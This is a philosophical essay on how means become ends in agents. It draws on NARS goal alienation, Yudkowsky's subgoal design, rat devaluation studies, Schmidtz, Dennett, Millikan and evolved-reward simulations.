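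Wang concludes that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, and that banning it would mean banning intelligence. Designers could let a system derive only goals it can prove consistent with its original ones, but Wang thinks such a system would be like a conventional computer, which does only what users literally ask. He also credits alienation with much that people admire. People play games and listen to music for fun, whatever purpose these activities once served, and many of the most successful scientists and athletes enjoy the work itself more than the money or fame.

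This argument confuses two ways a derived goal can fail to serve its parent. A system with limited knowledge will sometimes choose a means that doesn't work, but this can happen even if it never wants the means for its own sake. A means becomes an end only if the system keeps pursuing it when the parent goal is gone or when it no longer believes the means will help. Uncertainty doesn't make this inevitable, because a program could act on beliefs it can't prove and still record which goal each action is supposed to serve. Limited memory means it can't keep every record forever, but it could keep the recent or important ones. So Wang's premises support the view that some alienation is likely and that preventing it takes resources, but not that intelligence requires it.

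An alienated goal still came from a parent goal and a belief, so Wang thinks designers who want to influence what a system does have to pay attention to its experience as well as the goals they give it. He doesn't infer from alienation that AI systems will be uncontrollable.

### Subgoals that depend on their parents

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed a design that keeps instrumental goals dependent on the goals they serve. It calls the AI's final goals "supergoals" and its instrumental goals "subgoals". A subgoal inherits its desirability from its parent goal, and keeps it only as long as the AI still wants the parent and expects the subgoal to bring it about.

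In Yudkowsky's example, an action has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has a desirability of 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to the action has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of the action's consequences becomes less valuable and the action's desirability falls to 19, the difference falls to 10.06 and the event's desirability falls to 8.35. In NARS, by contrast, a goal that has lost its link to the goal it was derived from would keep its strength until the program found a separate reason to change it.

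The AI stores subgoals, like the instrumental goals described earlier, only so that it doesn't have to predict how far each possible action would fulfil its supergoals.

The stored desirabilities can mislead even when each link in a chain is sound. Suppose buying a standby ticket usually gets Ines to Lisbon, and being in Lisbon usually means seeing her friend. But standby tickets are available only at weekends, when her friend is always away. An agent that passes desirability from seeing the friend to being in Lisbon, and from being in Lisbon to buying the ticket, will want the ticket. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed not to want it, because the ticket never leads to seeing the friend, which the AI can notice only by looking at the whole chain.

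That kind of checking takes time. When a supergoal or a belief changes, the AI has to update everything that depends on it, and until it finishes, some of its subgoals are out of date. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should use quick rules to build a plan one part at a time, and check the complete path to the supergoal only once, just before acting. This takes much less computation than checking every alternative, but the AI may overlook better plans.

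Yudkowsky also considers habits. If a programmer asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks, and then asks at 7:13, the AI might say that it is 6:13 because it has got used to starting its answer with "six". His remedy is for the AI to keep track of where its shortcuts came from, so that it can discard them when they stop serving the subgoal behind them. He thinks an AI would want to do this because it would regard a shortcut that ignores the circumstances as a mistake.

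A footnote describes a failure closer to Wang's. Suppose the AI's supergoal is something it has to do only once, and it succeeds. Every action should now have a desirability of zero. But if the AI hasn't finished updating its subgoals, some may still be marked as worth pursuing. It might lock on to those and keep pursuing them, even though the only goal that gave them value has been achieved.

Yudkowsky thinks designers can do similar damage deliberately. Someone who wants an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture, presumably wants to tell other people the answer, and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it. If the programmer makes the proof a supergoal, the AI has no access to these reasons. NARS loses the same kind of information whenever it forgets what a derived goal was for.

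The main advantage Wang claims for forgetting is that old goals may become useful again. But a system that keeps its links can take this into account. If more parcels will probably arrive tomorrow, a clear aisle has some value today as a means to delivering them. Yudkowsky treats the habit of leaving for the airport thirty minutes early similarly. It usually wastes half an hour but is worthwhile over many trips, so even a rule that someone applies every time can be a subgoal. Dropping the links still takes less effort when the system can't predict which goals will return, or when predicting would take more effort than clearing the aisle. It is riskier when a leftover goal could do serious harm. So the better design depends partly on how much effort it takes to check a goal compared with pursuing a pointless one.

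People asked Yudkowsky whether an AI might come to find a subgoal, such as curiosity, more interesting than its supergoal. He was writing about an AI whose programmers would design its goal system explicitly, and he answered that they were imagining a human mind, in which success brings pulses of pleasure that strengthen the preceding thoughts. However, agents can learn in a similar way. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe agents that repeatedly satisfy their basic needs and come to prefer certain subgoals along the way, because they store the value of setting those subgoals.

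Suppose an agent stores a value for a subgoal and, each time it reaches the subgoal, moves that value one fifth of the way towards the value of what it then obtains. If the stored value is 10 and the subgoal suddenly leads to nothing, the value falls to 8, 6.4 and 5.1 over the next three attempts, and to about 1.1 after ten. The agent pursues the subgoal for a while even though it no longer benefits, but the preference fades with experience. Allport's sailor still longs for the sea after years on land in which he could have discovered that he doesn't need it. A stored value can explain why an agent keeps pursuing a means for a time after it stops being useful, but something else has to explain why it would do so indefinitely.

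### Rats that work for food they don't want

Psychologists have tested whether animals keep track of what their actions are for. In an outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the food unappealing, usually by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn from new experience that pressing leads to something unpleasant. If it was pressing because it wanted the food and expected the lever to produce it, it should now press less.

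Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found this result in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their rats received two kinds of food pellet, one for pressing a lever and the other for free. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the earned pellets and others averse to the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those averse to the earned pellets pressed it less than the others. Nausea alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food.

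A year later, Adams reported that training changed this. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he devalued the food, but after 500 rewarded presses, devaluing it made no detectable difference. The heavily trained rats had also learned to dislike the pellets, so they were working for food they no longer wanted. Dickinson and colleagues found a similar effect of extended training in 1995. Psychologists usually conclude that practice turns an action aimed at a result into a habit, which a familiar situation triggers regardless of the result's current value.

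Training conditions other than the number of presses also matter. In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson reported that after extended training, rats that had learned two different actions for two different foods still responded to devaluation, while rats that had learned only one action for one food did not. Having to choose between actions may keep their results relevant to what the rat does.

The evidence for the effect of extended training in people is much weaker. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the effect in 2009. Volunteers pressed buttons to earn snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those who had trained for three days did not. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits by training people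 for longer, including two attempts to replicate the 2009 result. In a preregistered study run jointly by four laboratories, Pool and colleagues (2022) found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed the participants were, but that needs a separate test.

These failures don't show that people have no habits. A few days in a laboratory is very little practice compared with years of driving the same route, and volunteers have plenty of time to think about their actions. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues had people practise a set of responses and then change some of them. People tended to fall back on the old responses when they had to answer very quickly, but not when they had more time. So practice may prepare a response that people usually override. But the change from 100 to 500 presses in rats may not have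 a simple equivalent in people.

A heavily trained rat that keeps pressing a lever when it no longer values the food may still not have pressing the lever as an end in itself. An agent with a goal is disposed to do whatever it believes will achieve that goal, so a rat with the goal of pressing the lever should look for the lever when someone moves it, or work to get back to it when someone shuts it out. The rat's insensitivity to the value of the food doesn't show that it would do either. It may only be disposed to make a certain movement in a certain place, which is closer to a tic than to the sailor's longing.

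In 2003, Coutureau and Killcross gave another reason to doubt that extended training replaces one goal with another. They temporarily inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in heavily trained rats, and the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Apparently, the rats had still known what the lever was for, but habit had kept that knowledge from affecting their behavior.

A habit and a functionally autonomous goal can both outlast the goal that produced them. A habitual action no longer depends on any goal, whereas a functionally autonomous goal is a former means that the agent now pursues as an end, finding new means to it. The sailor, for example, might answer advertisements for crew or save up for a boat, neither of which he did when he first went to sea. The NARS robot also fits this description of functional autonomy, since the program would derive new goals, such as moving a pallet,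 from the alienated goal of clearing the aisle.

A means can become both a habit and an end, but habit alone doesn't make it an end. Yudkowsky notes that getting into the car to go to work is usually a reflex, and that people think of it as a means only when they lose their keys and have to consider the train. The driver's goal is still to get to work, not to be in the car. If Ines's class were only a habit, she might go on Tuesdays without thinking, but she probably wouldn't look for another teacher if the school closed.

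### Choosing a final end

Ines did not plan to start enjoying Portuguese for itself. Schmidtz argues that people can also acquire final ends on purpose, and for a reason. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career. She decides that becoming a surgeon would give her the kind of career she wants, and goes to medical school. Later she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls Kate's original goal a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another end.

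Schmidtz argues that Kate's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. This is his answer to the obvious objection that if she chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery is a means to having a career. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. But her teenage goal was to settle on something, and she fulfills it by settling on surgery. That goal then disappears, while her wish to be a surgeon remains.

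Schmidtz thinks that people often choose a final end for some reason other than its seeming good in itself, so the two reasons can differ. He treats this as a question of psychology, not of definition. He encouraged his own love of writing partly because he knew it would help his career. If his reason for writing could never change, he would have to lose all interest in it when he retired, which he finds implausible.

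A harder problem is that Kate presumably still values having a career after she has one, and perhaps this continuing wish keeps her working. Schmidtz replies by distinguishing what someone values from what she is trying to get. He always values his car, but he has to go after it only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Similarly, Kate can value having a career without pursuing one, since she already has one.

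This reply doesn't settle the matter, because people also do things to keep what they already have. Someone with healthy teeth brushes them to keep them healthy. Kate might likewise perform operations to keep her career, in which case surgery would still be a means. To test this, suppose she could be sure of an equally absorbing career in something else, with the same income and no trouble switching. If she cares only about having a career, she should be indifferent between the two. If she would still be sorry to leave surgery, she wants something about it that the need for a career doesn't explain. She might want it for her patients' sake, so the test rules out only one further goal at a time. But it does show that something first chosen to solve a practical problem can later become a final end.

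Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, explains why someone would want to solve that problem. He argues that final ends are themselves useful, as well as being what means are useful for. Without any final ends, a person would have nothing worth doing, since no activity would lead to anything she cared about, and she would be bored and aimless. Having a final end gives her useful work to do, so it benefits her whether or not she ever achieves it.

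This usefulness depends on the agent pursuing the end for its own sake. Suppose a retired man takes up gardening only because he has read that people need something to care about. As long as he thinks of his roses as a treatment for boredom, he doesn't care about them, so he lacks what was supposed to help him. He has a good reason to have the goal of growing roses for their own sake, but a reason to have that goal is different from a reason to grow roses.

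Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, illustrates a similar difficulty. A toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink it the next afternoon. You would get the money before that afternoon and wouldn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. It seems you can't form the intention, because you know you will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes. The benefit comes from having the intention, not from doing what you intend. If adopting a final end were like this, nobody could adopt one simply because having it would be useful.

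Frankfurt thinks people can't directly decide what to love or care about. But this is compatible with Schmidtz's account if choosing an end takes time. People who think more closely about surgery or gardening can find something in it to value, but they would find nothing in the toxin. Kate can decide to enrol and practise, which are ordinary means to her goal of settling on a career. Whether she comes to want surgery for its own sake depends on what she finds in it and what she is like. Schmidtz says a student may choose philosophy partly because he expects to come to see it as good in itself. He can predict this change and make it more likely, even if he can't bring it about just by deciding to.

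If Kate lost all interest in surgery as soon as something else met the need that led her to choose it, that would show surgery had never become a final end for her. Giving it up because the hours were ruining her health wouldn't show that she had wanted it only as a means to a good life, since people also give up things they want for their own sake when pursuing them does too much harm. She could also want surgery for its own sake and still remember choosing it for a reason.

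Kate didn't choose to want a career, and Schmidtz thinks most people simply find themselves wanting to survive and to be good at what they do. Unless they have a reason to reject these unchosen ends, people can use them to judge which new ends are worth adopting.

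## Whether an organism's goals are derived from natural selection

Nobody chooses to get hungry, and few people choose to want to survive. The obvious explanation is that humans descend from animals that had these goals and left more offspring as a result. Some philosophers go further and think a human being's purposes are derived from natural selection the way a machine's purposes are derived from its designer.

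### The robot and the sleeper

In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a thought experiment to argue that an organism's goals are derived from natural selection. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four hundred years. You could build it into a fixed installation, but then it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway through the site. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger.

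Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete for fuel with robots that guard other sleepers, or form alliances with them. It will derive subsidiary goals from its circumstances and its ultimate goal of keeping you alive, and some of these could occupy it for a century. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you and pursue a different mission.

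Philosophers including Jerry Fodor and John Searle held that machines have only derived intentionality. "Intentionality" here means being about something, as a belief can be about the weather, rather than having intentions. A map is about a city only because people made it and use it as a map. On this view, the same is true of the robot's inner states, however cleverly it behaves, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett replied that if the robot's intentionality is derived from yours, then yours is derived too. He borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, because genes, like the sleeper, cannot look after themselves.

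Dennett starts from his opponents' premise that a machine built to serve someone's purpose has only derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is. He adds that natural selection designed organisms to preserve genes, much as you might design a robot to preserve you, and that no difference between the two kinds of design matters here. It follows that organisms, including humans, also have only derived intentionality. Someone who finds this absurd can reject the first premise and allow that the robot has purposes of its own. Dennett accepts the conclusion and doesn't think it makes human thoughts any less real.

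The argument is officially about meaning, but it also concerns purposes, because Dennett thinks that what a state means depends on what it is for. His simplest example is the coin detector in an American drinks machine, which accepts quarters. Panama has had a coin of the same size and weight, the quarter-balboa. If a Panamanian company picks the detector to accept those coins, accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the detector has changed. Only its users' purposes determine which coins it accepts by mistake.

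Even if people's goals derive from natural selection, people don't necessarily pursue them for the sake of their genes. Suppose selection helps explain why a state of Ines's brain is a desire to see her friend rather than a different desire or a belief. Selection then helps determine what her goal is, but she need not have that goal for any further purpose. Dennett says that people's interests can diverge from those of their genes, and that people can learn to ignore the preservation of their genes and decide for themselves what the highest good is. The robot in his thought experiment can likewise abandon the sleeper it was built to protect. If Dennett is right, human goals are historically derived, but some may still be final, meaning that people don't pursue them for the sake of anything else.

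### Whether selection has purposes to pass on

The robot can get a purpose from the sleeper because the sleeper wants to wake up in 2401, but genes don't want anything. Dennett agrees that genes are mindless, and says they benefit from the design but don't do the designing. He thinks an organism's purposes come from the process of selection, which can favour a structure for one of its effects and not for another. Hearts make a rhythmic sound as well as pumping blood, but animals with hearts left more offspring because of the pumping. Dennett thinks it is an advantage that selection represents nothing, because if it had thoughts, we would have to ask where they got their meaning.

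This is a good answer about functions, since hearts are for pumping even though nobody intended them to be. But the sleeper gives the robot more than a function. If the robot wanders off, it defeats the plans of someone who was relying on it. If a couple decide not to have children, copies of their genes become slightly rarer, but nobody's plan has failed. A thing has an assigned purpose only if someone makes it or uses it for that purpose, and natural selection isn't an agent. So the difference between the two kinds of design matters to whether organisms have assigned purposes, even if it doesn't matter to whether their parts have functions.

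Another objection is that selection has no foresight. It can preserve a useful variation that happens to arise, but nothing ensures that one will, whereas an engineer can see a problem coming and look for a solution. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, accepts that selection only filters and does not always find the best design. When parasites castrate the snails they live in, the snails may evolve a good defence, or they may die out. But he thinks selection and engineers differ only in degree, because some engineers habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and no engineer is certain to think of the right one.

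The comparison with dull engineers shows that good design doesn't require much foresight. But even a dull engineer has some idea of what the device is supposed to do, and natural selection never does. This difference matters if a derived purpose must come from a mind that already had it, but not if the organism only needs a function.

### Nanay's biological objections

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, sets these worries aside and questions the biological assumption. If our intentionality is derived from selection, he argues, selection must at least help to explain why organisms have their traits. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, denies that it explains this about individuals. Suppose a mutation gives a female a useful trait that her brother lacks. Selection removes the brother, who dies young, and the sister passes the trait on to her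 daughter. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and she would have had it even if her uncle had survived.

Karen Neander answers that selection can explain traits when its effects accumulate. They don't accumulate when the fastest-growing kind of clay crystal takes over a pool. The crystal's structure stays the same, so selection explains only why the other kinds have gone. In living things, later changes build on earlier ones. As animals with simple eyes multiply, a mutation that improves the eye has more chances to occur, so a complex eye becomes more likely to appear at all.

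Nanay doesn't claim that Sober is right, and has himself defended the other side for cases where resources are limited. He also points out that Dennett needs selection to explain only why a trait is present in a population, not why a particular individual has it. But if selection only eliminates and never creates, it may not explain even that. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) complained that philosophers had dismissed the idea of survival machines as too radical, although the biology behind it was uncontested. Hardly anyone contests that human bodies are products of selection, but philosophers of biology disagree over what selection explains about them.

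Nanay's other objection is that one thing can help to explain another without the second being derived from the first. His shirt is white partly because he managed not to drip coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from his carefulness. The design of a corkscrew, by contrast, is sufficient to explain why the corkscrew has the function of opening bottles. This doesn't require anyone to have designed that particular corkscrew, as long as somebody designed corkscrews of its type.

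A baby's heart is a harder case because selection favoured the pumping of her ancestors' hearts, not of hers. We therefore have to say what makes her heart the same type of organ as theirs. We can't say that both have the function of pumping, because the function of her heart is what we are trying to explain. We can't use shape either, because fish hearts differ greatly from human ones and a malformed heart is still a heart.

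Nanay thinks common descent is the most promising way to sort organs into types without appealing to function. An eagle's eyes and an ancient amphibian's eyes count as the same type because the eagle inherited its eyes from such animals. But the eagle's wings also descend from the amphibian's forelegs, and wings and forelegs are different types. We could count only recent ancestors, but then the same amphibian would have to be recent enough for eyes and not for forelimbs. The relevant difference seems to be that selection favoured eyes for the same thing throughout, whereas it favoured forelimbs first for walking and later for flying. But using that difference sorts the organs by function again. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours isn't, though he doesn't infer that computers can't think.

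A defender of Dennett could reply that the circle is harmless. We can describe what past organs did, and whether their owners left more offspring as a result, without saying what any organ is for. The baby's organ is then for pumping because she inherited it from animals whose corresponding organs persisted because they pumped, whether or not we call it a heart. Some cases are borderline, such as the forelimbs of the first animals to glide, but they give us no reason to doubt the clear ones. I think this reply succeeds, but it defends only the claim that selection gives organs functions.

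### Millikan's derived proper functions

Selection can favour a trait only for effects that earlier instances of it had. It could give Ines's heart a function because her remote ancestors also had hearts. None of them wanted to fly to Lisbon, so if her desire to do so is new, it isn't obvious how selection could have given it a function.

Ruth Millikan answers this question in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. Roughly, something has a proper function if earlier things of its kind had an effect that helps explain why the kind still exists. Some mechanisms have the function of producing whatever suits the circumstances. What they produce has its own function, which Millikan calls a derived proper function.

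She gives the example of a chameleon. As she describes it, the mechanism that controls the animal's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If a chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has met before, its skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. Selection can't have favoured that pattern, but the pattern still has the function of matching that surface, because the mechanism's function is to produce a match.

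Desires can be treated in the same way. The mechanisms that form human desires persisted because people sometimes got what they wanted, which helped them survive and reproduce. A desire therefore has the function of bringing about what is desired. Ines's wish to see her friend has the function of getting her to see her friend, even though no earlier human had that wish. The function doesn't depend on how often desires succeed. Millikan points out that very few sperm reach an egg, though reaching one is their function.

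Millikan's theory explains more about individual purposes than the story of the sleeper does, because it allows people to have purposes as varied as their desires. It also clarifies what "derived" means. The function of Ines's wish to see her friend is derived from the function of a mechanism in her, but her reason for wanting to see her friend isn't to help that mechanism perform its function. If she wants never to have children, that desire has the function of keeping her childless, even though the mechanism behind it evolved because it helped her ancestors reproduce. The theory doesn't require us to say that reproducing is her real purpose.

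Suppose lightning assembled an exact duplicate of Ines out of swamp water. The duplicate would have no evolutionary history, so on this theory its inner states would have no proper functions, and Millikan accepts that it would have no desires. Yet it would save money, book a flight to Lisbon and look upset if the airline cancelled. If having a goal is being disposed to do whatever one believes will achieve it, the duplicate seems to have one. In that case, selection explains how humans came to have goals, but a history of selection isn't part of what it is to have a goal. Fred Dretske's alternative faces the same difficulty, because it derives the functions of inner states from what the individual has learned, and the duplicate has no history of learning.

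### Why a goal evolved and what the animal wants

Soon after hatching, a cuckoo chick rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The behaviour evolved because it leaves the chick with fewer rivals for its foster parents' food, but the chick has no idea that it has rivals. Dennett uses the example to show that there can be a reason for what an animal does that isn't the animal's own reason. It isn't even clear that the chick has the goal of emptying the nest.

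When an animal does have a goal, we can test whether it is the same as the effect that explains why the goal evolved by looking for cases where the animal can get one without the other. Juechems and Summerfield note in *Where does value come from?* that hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. A taste for sweetness presumably evolved because sweet foods were usually nourishing. The animals might be mistaking the saccharin for food, so this alone doesn't show that they want sweetness for its own sake. But people who buy diet drinks know that the drinks have almost no calories, and many choose them for that reason, so they can't want the sweetness as a means to calories.

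A couple who use contraception want to have sex while preventing reproduction, the effect that best explains why humans want sex. People also want children, but this is different from wanting to spread their genes. Parents can want an adopted child as much as a biological one, and few men are eager to donate to a sperm bank, even though doing so could spread their genes.

### Simulating the evolution of rewards

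If selection favours animals that leave more descendants, we might expect it to produce animals that want descendants and treat everything else as a means. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, investigated a version of this question with simulated agents that learn from reward. (Satinder Singh, the computer scientist, is not the Singh who modelled the intentions of artificial agents.) They separated the reward an agent receives from its fitness, a score that stands for reproductive success, and looked for

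r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens to an agent in its lifetime when it learns from r, and F(h) is its fitness over that lifetime. E is the average over the environments it might find itself in. The agent itself never receives F. It stores a value, Q, for each action in each situation and updates it after each step:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + 0.99 × the best Q available in the next situation)

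where α determines how fast it learns. An action can therefore acquire value by leading to later rewards, but every value comes originally from r. An obvious choice for r is a fitness-based reward, which depends only on whether something has just added to the agent's fitness.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step when it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The penalty had to be small, because otherwise the agent spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little.

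The other experiment used two boxes, placed in corners that varied between environments. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step before opening fully. The agent could eat only during that step, because the food escaped once the box was fully open. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness increased only when the agent ate, by one per meal. Some agents lived for 10,000 steps and could find food throughout. Others lived for 20,000 steps, with no food in the first half.

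In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions. A table lists the best ones and compares them with the best fitness-based rewards.

| | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
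| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

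Under the best rewards, a hungry agent gets a higher reward just after opening a box than at other times, whether or not it eats. When food is available only in the second half of the agent's life, the reward is −0.01 after opening a box and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes is still preferable. These agents spent the first half of their lives opening boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. The fitness-based reward was the same at every step of the first half, so an agent couldn't learn from it that boxes were worth opening.

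The best reward also led agents to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes about ten steps to close, and the trip to the other box is usually shorter, so they could eat more often this way. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. With some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

Agents that got no food in the first half of their lives can't have learned to value opening boxes from the meals it led to, because it hadn't led to any yet. The search favoured a reward for opening boxes because of the meals that came later. The value of opening boxes therefore derives historically from fitness, but the agents didn't derive it from anything they had learned about food.

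Singh and colleagues also tested an agent that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, but the agent could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It planned as though its current observation told it everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. The researchers gave it a reward of

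β_F × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The best weights they found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. An action that the agent hadn't taken there for ten steps earned 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, roughly six times as much as the eating term. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate an average of 409 worms. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they got stuck.

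So an agent that cared mostly about novelty ate nearly 400 times as much as one that cared only about eating. This happened because the agents had limited abilities. Given a long enough life, a stable world and a good enough learning method, an agent with a simple fitness-based reward would eventually learn the best behaviour in the box experiment. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels make a similar point about people. If we fully understood how the world worked, wanting as many descendants as possible would serve our fitness better than wanting food and sex. Since we don't, wanting food and sex for themselves can serve it better.

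Part of this result was guaranteed by design, because the researchers included the fitness-based rewards among those they tried, so the best reward couldn't do worse than they did. The researchers also chose which features of the world a reward could depend on, and included novelty because they expected it to help. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* reports that a different search method also found rewards that improved on the natural one for the task. These experiments show how selection could produce animals that care about things other than reproduction, but they can't establish which things real animals came to care about, or that a reward is the same thing as a goal.

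### What an animal wants to begin with

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals start with a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and learn all their other motives. For example, a sound that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding too. On Hull's theory, a monkey that likes solving puzzles must have learned to like them because solving them led to a reward such as food.

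Animals are more curious than this theory allows. Singh and colleagues describe monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward, and rats that crossed electrified grids to explore somewhere new. Learning doesn't seem to explain such behaviour. Children start to explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with food. Also, a sound that has become rewarding by coming before food loses its appeal if the food stops coming, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding. So curiosity is probably an original goal, or at least the product of an original disposition.

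Singh and colleagues think rewards like food and rewards like play differ only in degree. Eating is more closely connected to reproduction than childhood play is, but neither is reproduction itself. Even sex only makes reproduction more likely. If hunger counts as an original goal, its closer connection to reproduction is no reason to treat curiosity as less original.

Juechems and Summerfield ask how an animal could tell that anything is rewarding. A video game awards points, and a researcher can write a reward function for a program, but nothing in a forest tells an animal how many points an apple is worth. The animal gets only the taste of the apple, and has to work out its value for itself. They call this the "reward paradox". They suggest that the brain keeps track of the body's current state and compares it with a desired state, or set point. An action's value is how much closer it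 brings the animal to the set point:

R = δ_before − δ_after

Here δ is the distance from the set point. In one version of the model, we find it by squaring the shortfall in each thing the body needs, adding the squares and taking the square root.

Suppose an animal is three units short of food and four short of water. Its distance from the set point is √(9 + 16) = 5. A unit of water would reduce this to √(9 + 9), or about 4.24, so the water is worth 0.76. A unit of food would reduce it to √(4 + 16), or about 4.47, so the food is worth 0.53. If the animal drinks until it has all the water it needs, another unit of water would take it past the set point and be worth −0.16, while a unit of food would be worth 1. The value of the same unit of water therefore depends on the state of the animal's body.

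This theory explains why a thirsty monkey will work for water and later stop, but it doesn't explain all motivation. Animals keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and people eat dessert when they are full. Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour is due to liking alone, though they think there may be other explanations for some of the animal experiments.

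A bodily set point can control what the body does without being a goal, so the set points for food and water may not be original goals, even though they are presumably innate. When a dog is short of water, its kidneys produce more concentrated urine, whatever the dog believes. The dog also looks for something to drink, and here it seems to have a goal, which is to drink rather than to restore the concentration of its blood.

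The difference is clearest when someone has a fever. Suppose an infection raises Ines's temperature set point to 39°C while her temperature is still 38°C. She shivers and gets under a blanket, and according to the formula, warming up is valuable because it brings her closer to the set point. She wants to feel warmer, but she doesn't want a temperature of 39°C, and she takes paracetamol to bring her fever down. Her set point explains why the blanket appeals to her, but it isn't one of her goals.

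Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, assumes that minds assign rewards "subpersonally", meaning that processes within a person assign them, rather than the person herself. This fits the fever example, where the process that compares Ines's temperature with the set point is part of the mechanism that makes her want the blanket. A supporter of Schroeder's theory might disagree. On his theory, if Ines's brain uses representations of a temperature of 39°C to drive reward-based learning, she wants that temperature as well as wanting the opposite. Most people would probably take this as an objection to the theory.

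Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea of a set point to ambitions, such as becoming a lawyer. These set points look like goals, because a student who wants to be a lawyer knows what she is aiming at and will change her plans if she learns of a better way to get there. As evidence, Juechems and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people ran a virtual zoo, and their pay depended on the number of lions or elephants they had, whichever was smaller. The participants took account of how unbalanced their zoos were as well as how many animals were on offer. But balance was a means to earning money, so the experiment shows only that people can steer towards a target, not that they want to reach it for its own sake.

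The theory also doesn't explain where such ambitions come from. If becoming a lawyer is rewarding only because the student has already made it her goal, that reward can't be why she chose it. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people may derive some ambitions from simpler needs and pick up others from friends or advertising, and that the process is probably partly arbitrary, but they admit that they don't know how it works.

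## Whether a designed agent can have goals of its own

When a company builds a robot to deliver parcels around a warehouse, the goal of delivering parcels clearly comes from the company. It is less clear whether the robot has this goal too or is only a means to the company's goal.

Serving a purpose, as a corkscrew does, is different from having a goal. We can tell the two apart by imagining that people's wants change while the object stays the same. If a company goes bankrupt while its delivery robot is still switched on, delivering parcels no longer serves anyone's purpose. But the robot may carry on, taking another aisle when one is blocked and going back for a parcel it has dropped. It behaves as though it has a goal, but many philosophers think this appearance is misleading.

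### Why artefacts might only serve purposes

In the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant compared a watch with a tree. Each part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, and one part moves another. But the watch can't repair itself or make more watches, whereas a tree circulates its own sap, heals damage and produces seeds. Kant concluded that an organism is in a way both the cause and the effect of itself.

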